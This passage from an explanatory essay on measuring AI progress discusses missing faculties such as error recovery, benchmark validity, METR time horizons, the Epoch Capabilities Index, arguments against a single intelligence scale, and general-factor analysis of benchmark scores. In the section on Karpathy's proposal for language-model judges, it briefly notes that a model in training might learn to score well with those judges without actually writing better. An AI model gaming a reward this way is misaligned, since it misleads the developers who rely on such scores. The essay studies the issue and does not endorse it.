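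In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest why such faculties would be missing. Models learn mostly from what people have written and recorded, which shows the results of thinking much more often than the process. For example, programmers publish code that works but seldom describe realising that an earlier approach was hopeless. Faculties that leave few traces in the data are therefore hard to learn. The paper's examples include lifelong learning, awareness of one's own performance (metacognition), and the flexibility to change strategy after failure.

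In their main example, a small programming job, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but none did the whole job reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which the rules do not allow. The researchers then worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it about its failures. It had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it persisted with its failing approach.

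This example covers only one task, with models that are now about a year old, and Mineault and colleagues say that later models may have solved it. They did not test human programmers, though they expect that even a novice would have checked the positions. The example shows that an agent can have the right tool and still not use it after repeated failure, but not how common this is or whether a faculty is absent or only unreliable.

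Their broader evidence comes from METR's time horizons. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun has used this kind of argument against language models, and Mineault and colleagues cite him for it. The calculation does not apply to a worker who notices and repairs mistakes, because a failed step no longer ruins the job.

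The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon roughly indicates whether the model recovers from its errors. If failure is equally likely at every moment, the ratio is about 0.32, and a lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as jobs get longer. Mineault and colleagues find ratios of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos and 0.04 for people. The 50% horizon grew 240-fold across those models, but the ratio did not change. They conclude that models now make fewer errors per step but are no better at recovering from them.

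These ratios support only tentative conclusions. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten METR's curve, which lowers the ratio for models. The human figure comes from only two data points (people completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and a fifth of the 16-hour ones). In the same data, Mythos already has a longer 50% horizon, about 16 hours, than the people in METR's sample. The claim is therefore about how success declines with task length, and it can hold even if models do better than people on long tasks.

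Unlike Marcus, who wants a different design, Mineault and colleagues think current methods could supply the missing faculties. They suspect that the extra training developers have given models since GPT-4 has already recovered some of these faculties. They propose to supply the rest with new kinds of data, such as eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud and measurements of brain activity.

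### What a test score shows

Mitchell's argument applies even to tasks that models do very well. When a person passes a bar exam, an employer can infer much about what else that person can do, because related human skills tend to go together. The inference also assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised vast amounts of online text. A model may reach the same answers in a different way, and how it reaches them determines what it can do when the questions change.

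She gives an example from 2018, when researchers reported that a neural network classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was relying partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions, so it would have been less accurate without them than its score suggested. In another case, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

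A third example in The Yale Review is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the five is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such details. Those models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble with distraction, as Wu and colleagues found with their impossible-premise test.

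Mitchell also concludes that most jobs are more than a collection of separate tasks, since people have to see how the tasks relate and adapt when circumstances change. She recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

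Mitchell's argument is a good reason not to assume, without testing, that a machine with one ability also has another, but it is not evidence that the other ability is absent. A machine that works differently from people may pass or fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. She recommends the kind of control experiment that psychologists use with babies and animals, in which they vary a task to find out how the subject solves it.

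### Replies from evidence and from expectation

The best-supported reply is that models have repeatedly done what sceptics thought they couldn't. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025. He also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because nobody had found a proof before.

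Karpathy has revised his judgement of coding agents. In October 2025 he told Patel that they had been of little use in building one of his projects. In early 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December" and basically work since.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that models could never do original mathematics or substantial programming, but weaker evidence against the explanation from checkable rewards, which predicts the fastest progress in those fields. Fixing a well-known failure may also leave its cause in place. Karpathy notes that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", that developers patched this, and that the car-wash question then replaced it as an example of failure.

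Another reply is that practice on checkable tasks teaches generally useful methods. Karpathy's review of 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), supports part of this claim. It describes how models trained on mathematics and code puzzles learned to divide problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone programming these strategies. The evidence from real work is mixed on whether the strategies also help with tasks that no program can check.

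The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks may also move as models improve. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave 12 models from a three-year period the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check could not have graded them, so the task would have looked uncheckable. A finer measure showed steady progress from early on. This evidence comes from a single task, however, and reproducing known research has a clearer standard of success than, say, choosing a research question.

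Karpathy's suggestion that panels of language models could judge writing is still mostly an expectation. The judges would need to recognise good work reliably, and a model in training might learn to score well with them without writing better. In 2026 Karpathy complained that agents' code was often bloated and awkward, and that models could not simplify a small program of his even when he asked repeatedly. He blamed the lack of a good reward for elegance and expected the companies to fix it.

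The reply about memory also relies heavily on expectation. Patel suggested to Karpathy that lasting memory could emerge if developers rewarded models for using information across many sessions, perhaps by writing notes to an external store. Karpathy was doubtful because a model would still start each session from the same state. By 2026, however, he was using language models to compile documents into wikis that they could keep updating. Such a wiki solves part of the problem, since a model can look up facts it would otherwise have lost. It is less clear that notes can replace practice, because a person who has done a job for a year has skills that would be hard to write down. A model that relies on notes may have to work those skills out again each session.

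According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects artificial general intelligence within a couple of years and thinks it will still be jagged, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. This is a more modest prediction than that every gap will close, because the weak abilities need only become good enough, even if the strong ones stay far ahead. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the forecast, which so far rests mainly on Brockman's confidence in the models the company is building.

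## The view that intelligence has no single scale on which to grow

Supporters and critics of the exponential view disagree about how far AI's growth extends, but both assume that it makes sense to ask how much more intelligent a system has become. A third group rejects that assumption. Some in this group argue on philosophical grounds that nobody can rank all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. Others accept a rough ranking but object to assigning numbers to it. A ranking shows that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 but not by how much, and nobody can calculate a growth rate without knowing the size of the difference.

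### Minds without a ladder

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of Wired magazine, argued in his Backchannel essay *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has no single scale. Zoologists can measure many kinds of thinking, but no measure puts animals such as a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is far worse than people at most other things. Kelly applied the same reasoning to machines, noting that calculators already outdo people at arithmetic and arguing that future systems will think in ways that do not exist in nature.

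He also forecast that no single system will do everything better than people do, because, he argued, every design involves trade-offs. Machines as a class can beat any person at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This forecast is about what engineers will manage to build, so it could be wrong even if intelligence has many dimensions.

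Kelly found no evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially on any measure. Only the resources that people put into AI were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Exponential growth in effort therefore adds levels at a steady pace. The same history is exponential if one counts computation and linear if one counts levels, and the present dispute is more or less about which to count.

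The essay's denial of exponential progress now looks weaker than its argument about animals. Kelly had said he could find nothing in AI's performance that doubled regularly, but METR's time horizons now do so fairly regularly. There is also a tension in his position, because if nobody can measure smartness, he had no basis for saying that AIs are not getting twice as smart every ten years.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI climbs from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings fall at least roughly on one line. "Linear" here describes the ranking, not the speed of growth. Even a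 claim of exponential growth needs the linear model, because charting that growth requires a single scale of intelligence.

The argument begins with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Anyone who wants a single number must first divide these into types of task, then measure the system on each type, decide how much each type counts, and choose a rule for combining the results. Reasonable people could make each of these choices differently. If one set of choices (Model X) gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another (Model Y) that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

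The choice of weights can greatly change the measured growth rate. Suppose that in one year a system's level rises from 10 to 80 on one ability and from 10 to 12 on another. With equal weights, the average grows 4.6-fold. If the first ability counts for a tenth of the total, the average grows 1.9-fold, and other weights give anything between 1.2-fold and eightfold. The system improves under any of these weightings, but there is no special reason to treat any one of the results as the growth rate of its intelligence.

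One response is to measure intelligence by a human standard, weighting abilities by how much they matter to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this favours whatever our species happens to do well. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and an intelligent dolphin might expect a test to include echolocation. They prefer to admit the bias, calling the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. They compare such failures to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as proof that people lack intelligence. On this view, a model that recommends walking to the car wash has a blind spot, but neither that failure nor a high score on an IQ test is good evidence about the rest of its abilities.

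Part of their case depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated, which is a factual question. They write that a single number loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If abilities rose closely together, most choices of weights would give similar growth rates, and the difference between Model X and Model Y would hardly matter.

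The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. These can grow at different speeds. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, but people can now achieve far more together, such as travelling to the Moon, because they have accumulated tools, knowledge and ways of cooperating.

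If a shortage of reasoning is the main thing holding people back, rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities should soon bring rapid growth in what it can achieve. Kelly thinks reasoning is only one obstacle among many, in which case those abilities could grow exponentially with only a modest effect on what AI achieves. He argues that experiments on living cells cannot go faster than the cells themselves, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

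### Large machines and chimpanzees

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, responds to this view by quoting *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper that argues no machine could ever be larger than a human. According to the paper, "human-level largeness" is undefined because largeness might mean height, weight or volume, people differ on all of them, and there is no single accepted measure. Yet a cargo ship is larger than a person. When the difference is great enough, every sensible measure gives the same answer, so the lack of an agreed measure doesn't matter.

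This is a good reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The newsletter's author proposes a matching definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than people. That point may be hard to date, just as it is hard to name the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but it happens eventually.

The definition is hard to meet. A system that is better than another at every ability comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted, but with one lasting weakness it would fall behind under some weightings. Kenny Easwaran, a professor whose objections helped to shape the newsletter's argument, expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and are in fact bad for them. He thinks they will learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on the light when they enter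 a dark room. The newsletter's author concedes that people don't beat chimpanzees at everything either, and turns instead to a different standard, the power to reshape the world.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, makes the same argument. It grants that intelligence is not one quantity and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But human intelligence also has many limits, and there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open between AI and people. The comparison is persuasive about where AI might end up, but it does not help show how fast AI is getting there, because nobody has quantified the gap between people and chimpanzees.

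Suppose a machine grows larger without changing shape or density, and its height doubles every three years. Its weight grows eightfold in that time, which means the weight doubles every year. An observer measuring height and another measuring weight would disagree about the doubling time, but both would report exponential growth. They would agree on this because height and weight have true zeros and weight rises as a power of height. Two of the main measures of AI progress are unusual in lacking this relationship. When one grows exponentially, the other rises in a straight line.

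### What a growth rate requires

Gregory Lewis (2026) gives the fullest treatment of this problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August. He objects that people draw conclusions such as "exponential" or "hitting a wall" from the shape of a curve when the numbers on the vertical axis cannot support them. He does not deny that AI systems are improving.

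The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, like the finishing positions in a race. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 from worst to best, one could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 8 without losing any information. The first set of labels forms a straight line on a chart and the second forms an exponential curve, so neither shape shows how fast intelligence is growing.

On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. Celsius is the usual example, because a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as one from 30 to 40. With such a scale, it makes sense to say progress has sped up or slowed down. But 2 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 1 degree, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, 2 degrees is about 0.4% hotter than 1 degree.

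A ratio scale, such as length, money or hours, has equal steps and a true zero. "Twice as much" only has a meaning on a ratio scale, so doubling times, and therefore claims of exponential growth, need one. If a quantity runs 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, moving the zero by 100 turns the series into 101, 102, 104, 108, which grows by less than 4% a year. An interval scale, which has equal steps but no true zero, would still show that the yearly gains double from 1 to 2 to 4, which is a kind of acceleration, but not how long capability itself takes to double.

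A benchmark score is on a ratio scale if it measures only performance on the benchmark, since answering 20% of the questions correctly is twice as many as 10%. People usually care about something else, such as how good the model is at mathematics. The distances between scores match distances in what people care about only if the score follows the tested ability almost exactly and that ability is almost identical to what they care about. Lewis compares sprinting with football. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps in football and is easy to measure, but nobody can say what a footballer half as good as Zinedine Zidane would be.

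In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob uses FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, to illustrate the difficulty. Its main set then had 300 problems, so a model whose score rose by 20 percentage points had solved 60 more of them. A new training method may have greatly improved the model's mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been much alike and the model may have learned the one skill they needed. The score is the same in both cases, and only someone who looked at the problems could tell which had happened. Vaintrob adds that even the ranking of models can be doubtful, since one model may do better on the easier problems and another on the hardest.

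Ratings from head-to-head contests are more promising. The Bradley–Terry model, on which chess's Elo ratings depend, gives every player a strength with a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. This works for chess because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning, but it transfers poorly to other work. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but that does not mean it is a thousand times better at programming. Lewis has doubts even about chess. He is reluctant to call the best engines infinitely better than people, although they never lose to them, because they win mainly by never making a clear mistake.

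### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most developed attempt at a general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. The index combines 41 of them. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

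Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that the index predicts for the model on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, passes through 50% when C equals D, and levels off near 100%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

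| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper benchmark separates models near its level very well but does little to separate the rest, which all score near zero or near 100%.

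Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It does not use a model's release date or the amount of computation that went into it. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

An invented example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one. On the logistic curve, these scores put its capability 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units harder. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its capability 1 unit above that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one.

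The index's numerical scale is a convention. Adding the same amount to every C and D, or stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. GPT-5 first had a value of 2.7, but Epoch AI later set it at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Because the index has no true zero, these values do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. It also says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

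On this scale, the best models have improved along a nearly straight line that steepened once, around the middle of 2024. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 155.6, a gain of 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 11 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the index has limits. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low even if it excels in its field. A model's score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much by presenting separate versions for software engineering, mathematics and other fields.

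Comparing models with people is even harder, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but difficult for models, so they have no single difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put AIs and humans on one axis, and gives each test-taker four abilities instead. The *ADELE technical blog* recommends defining a set of abilities in advance instead of extracting them from whatever benchmarks exist.

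### What fixes the size of a step

Lewis's main criticism is that the equal steps of the ECI come from the formula and not from the models. Consider an invented model family that improves on one test over three years:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Logarithm of the odds (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

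Progress slows when measured by score, with gains of 17, 13 and 9 points. It is exponential when measured by odds, which double every year, and steady when measured by the logarithm of the odds, the scale used in the logistic curve. All three rows put the models in the same order and contain the same information.

More data can't show which of the last two rows is right. Instead of a capability C that rises in equal steps, Epoch AI could report a strength that doubles each time C goes up by a fixed amount, and rewrite the formula to use ratios instead of differences. Every predicted score on every benchmark would stay the same, so no test result could favour one version over the other.

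Data could in principle distinguish between curves with different shapes. Chess organisations, for example, changed the curve behind their ratings because the old one predicted too few upsets. But the curves differ mostly at very high and very low scores, where AI benchmarks are noisy. In the paper behind the index, a logistic curve and a straight line with its ends cut off fit the scores about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

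Lewis treats this as a limited problem. Reasonable curves produce broadly similar charts, and he finds that a model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its plain rank. He is more troubled that the index assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Under that assumption, a rise from 22% to 37% must represent as much progress as one from 88% to 95% on every benchmark of a given slope, whether it tests chess puzzles or biology. Without it, the data determine only the order of the models.

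The paper describes a case where the index and people's impressions disagree. It estimates that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was possibly double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people had found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that the models released in between made GPT-5 seem less of an advance, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because they rest on few scores. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the step sizes are products of the method, so there was never a reason to expect them to match what people find impressive. The impressions may be wrong, but there is no third measurement to show whether they are.

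Benchmark makers add another distortion by choosing tasks on which the current leading models differ, since a test that every model passes or fails can't distinguish between them. Lewis illustrates the danger with rankings. If Anthropic released a much better model in one go, the top rank would rise by one, but if it released the same improvement in a hundred small steps, a chart of ranks would show much faster progress. The ECI is less crude than a ranking, but new benchmarks can affect it in a similar way. If they measure increasingly fine differences over an increasingly narrow range of ability, and the method gets the benchmarks' slopes wrong, slowing progress can look steady.

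He thinks this may have happened in 2024. The ECI rose faster from about the middle of that year, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The general scale may therefore have come to favour the skills at which the new models were best.

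METR's suite is similarly divided. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and the rest is mostly longer tasks. Horizons began to grow faster at about the time models had mastered the short actions. The acceleration in both charts may therefore come from the same flaw, in which case the ECI does not independently confirm METR's result. Vaintrob argues more generally that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent observations.

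Lewis himself says that this evidence is far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks really were more discriminating and the index had correctly allowed for that. He did not recalculate the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks. Progress also accelerated on a subset of mathematics tests, though not on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope. The acceleration of 2024 therefore has two possible explanations, and one cannot tell from the index which is right.

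### A straight line and an exponential for the same models

The ECI suggests steady progress, while METR's time horizons, on an ordinary axis, shoot upwards. Yet the two agree closely about the models themselves:

| Model | 50% time horizon | ECI | Doublings of the horizon since the model above | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 | | |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 150.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
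| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 719 minutes | 155.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of three or four index points. Epoch AI roughly estimated five points when it launched the index. An index that gains a fixed number of points with each doubling is logarithmic in the horizon, so it rises in a straight line if the horizon grows exponentially.

The difference between 4.1 and 3.2 means little. The third horizon includes METR's statistical correction of March 2026, and the first two do not. If the correction would lower GPT-5's figure by the full 20%, the two results become 4.3 and 2.7. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters far more, because METR's interval is so wide that the second result could be anything from about 1.3 to almost 10 points per doubling. Three models are too few to establish an exact law, and the relationship could change for later models.

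The agreement is not a coincidence, since the two methods use nearly the same formula. METR's estimate of a model's chance of success on a task, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), is equal to

σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

This is Epoch AI's equation with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty, except that METR fits a slope to each model, while Epoch AI fits one to each benchmark. METR reports the horizon, h, and Epoch AI reports the counterpart of log h. A commenter on Lewis's post made much the same observation, that steady progress on one scale is exponential progress on the other, in different units.

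Even on a single set of tasks, the size of a model's improvement depends on how it is measured. Lewis found that each additional six percentage points of tasks solved on METR's suite corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. If a model goes from solving 50% of the tasks to solving 80%, its score rises by 30 percentage points and its time horizon becomes about 32 times longer.

Two people can therefore look at these charts, draw opposite conclusions about whether AI is growing exponentially, and still make identical predictions. If the index gains 10 points a year and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to four points, the horizon will double about every five months, so anyone who predicts one trend is also predicting the other. They start to disagree when they infer gradual change in the world from the steady gain in index points, or explosive change from the doubling hours.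 The charts don't show which inference is right.

### What survives without a scale

Lewis thinks measurements of AI have some use. A model that does better than another on a range of tests is probably the better model, even if nobody knows by how much. People can sometimes compare gaps as well as ranks. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. People can make that judgement without a unit of democracy, but they cannot calculate a growth rate from it.

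Dates can also be used without assuming a single scale of intelligence, since anyone can check whether a model had solved an open problem in mathematics by a given month. Vaintrob recommends recording when a system first does a stated task, and putting old and new outputs side by side to show how much has changed. A list of such dates can show that people underestimated AI, but it can't show a doubling time, because whoever compiles the list decides how far apart the milestones are.

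This criticism also doesn't apply to growth in quantities with real units. A company's revenue can double, and the cost of a completed task can halve. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's progress, since a doubling of unemployment matters in a way that an ECI of 300 may not. But these figures lag behind the technology and depend on many other things. Extrapolating a trend can also be unsound even when it is measured in real units. One commenter pointed out that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

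The hour of human work is the strongest candidate for a natural unit of AI ability. The ECI derives a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, so the index has no anchor outside AI. METR measures or estimates how long a task takes people, which gives its difficulty before any model attempts it. METR also discovered that models' success falls in a regular way as that time increases, which was not guaranteed in advance. Hours have a true zero, and employers already pay by the hour. Lewis himself allows that being able to do tasks twice as long is "not a crazy bid" for being twice as productive.

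He objects that the exponential may come from the people METR timed. Psychologists who time people on test questions commonly find that the time grows exponentially as the questions get harder for the person. A student can spend weeks on an exam problem that a doctoral candidate solves in an afternoon, and few would call the doctoral candidate's ability a hundred times greater. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same factor, then a model whose ability improves in equal steps will have a horizon that really does grow exponentially in hours.

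The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside programmers at tasks from METR's code. Such differences between the people METR timed probably affect the horizons much more than their doubling time.

Lewis also points to a consequence that he finds absurd. METR's corrected horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, the step between these two neighbouring versions was larger than all earlier progress in AI put together. But this is absurd only if hours stand for intelligence. The horizon measures the longest job a model has an even chance of completing, and when any quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than its entire previous value.

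It is therefore meaningful to say that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, and METR's evidence supports this within the limits of its tasks. Concluding that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent also requires assuming that twice the hours means twice the intelligence, and nobody has found a way to test that assumption. Some tasks can't be measured in hours. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, and most physicists then probably could not have done it in any amount of time.

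## Whether AI abilities rise together and the weak ones catch up

The lack of a common scale would matter less if all of an AI system's abilities rose together, because progress in mathematics would then suggest progress in errands and clock reading too. Benchmark scores are in fact surprisingly correlated. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that the weak abilities are catching up, because two abilities can be perfectly correlated while one gains 30 points a year and the other gains three.

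### One factor behind most of the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, now called g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. His method, principal component analysis, expresses each score as a distance from the average model and then searches for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. For five benchmarks, that sum is

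G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + v₄z₄ + v₅z₅,

where the z's are a model's standardised scores and the v's are the weights.

His five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across 19 models, G accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. The weights are all between 0.44 and 0.46, so G is practically the plain average of the five. In people, a general factor typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variation.

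A general factor in AI abilities is compatible with Karpathy's remark that human abilities are correlated while AI's are jagged, because the factor describes how models differ from one another and his remark compares models with people. If every model is excellent at algebra and very bad at reading clocks, and each new one is a little better at both, the general factor will be strong and every model's profile will still be jagged.

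Other collections of scores give lower figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor that explains 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half for the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The share probably falls as the tasks become more varied, since Epoch AI's data cover exam questions, questions about videos, and the operation of a desktop computer. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one research group in 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one.

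Models score higher on the next-largest dimension in Epoch AI's data if they are good at office work and computer use, and lower if they are good at video understanding and the hardest mathematics. When the analyst was trying to name this odd combination, a colleague told him, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. The dimension is only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known interest in coding agents.

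Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one factor explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do many things. AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

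Benchmark scores would look much the same under the deep and contingent views. But on the deep view, clock reading should improve as a by-product of progress elsewhere, whereas on the contingent view it should improve only if developers work on it. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

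### How unrelated abilities come to correlate

A strong general factor can appear even where no common ability exists. Suppose separate teams at one company work on two unrelated skills, A and B, and each team raises its score by about 20 points a year.

| Model released in | Skill A | Skill B | A compared with its trend | B compared with its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25 | 18 | +5 | −2 |
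| Year 2 | 35 | 46 | −5 | +6 |
| Year 3 | 55 | 54 | −5 | −6 |
| Year 4 | 85 | 82 | +5 | +2 |

The correlation between skills A and B is 0.96, and a single factor accounts for 98% of the variation. With the yearly trend removed, the correlation is exactly zero, so a model that is unusually good at A for its year is no more likely than any other model from that year to be good at B. The skills correlate because both rise over the years, just as shoe size and reading ability correlate across a primary school because both increase with age.

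Krakauer applied this correction to real benchmark scores. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the general factor explained 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% of the variation in the original scores, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. The general factor in his data therefore doesn't come only from newer models scoring higher.

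AI abilities could still be rising together because of money. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones have had more computing power for every skill. In its analysis of correlations between benchmarks, Epoch AI warns that general capability correlates strongly with training computation as well as with release date. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and pairs from different fields correlated only a little less (0.68) than pairs from the same field (0.79). But some benchmarks cover a very wide range of models, such as METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

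Krakauer thinks the general factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following half-year and 64% after that, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models began to specialise. But the last figure is based on four models, which he says are too few to confirm the change. Saturation may also have contributed, because models that all score near the top of a test differ mainly by luck, and luck on one test does not correlate with luck on another.

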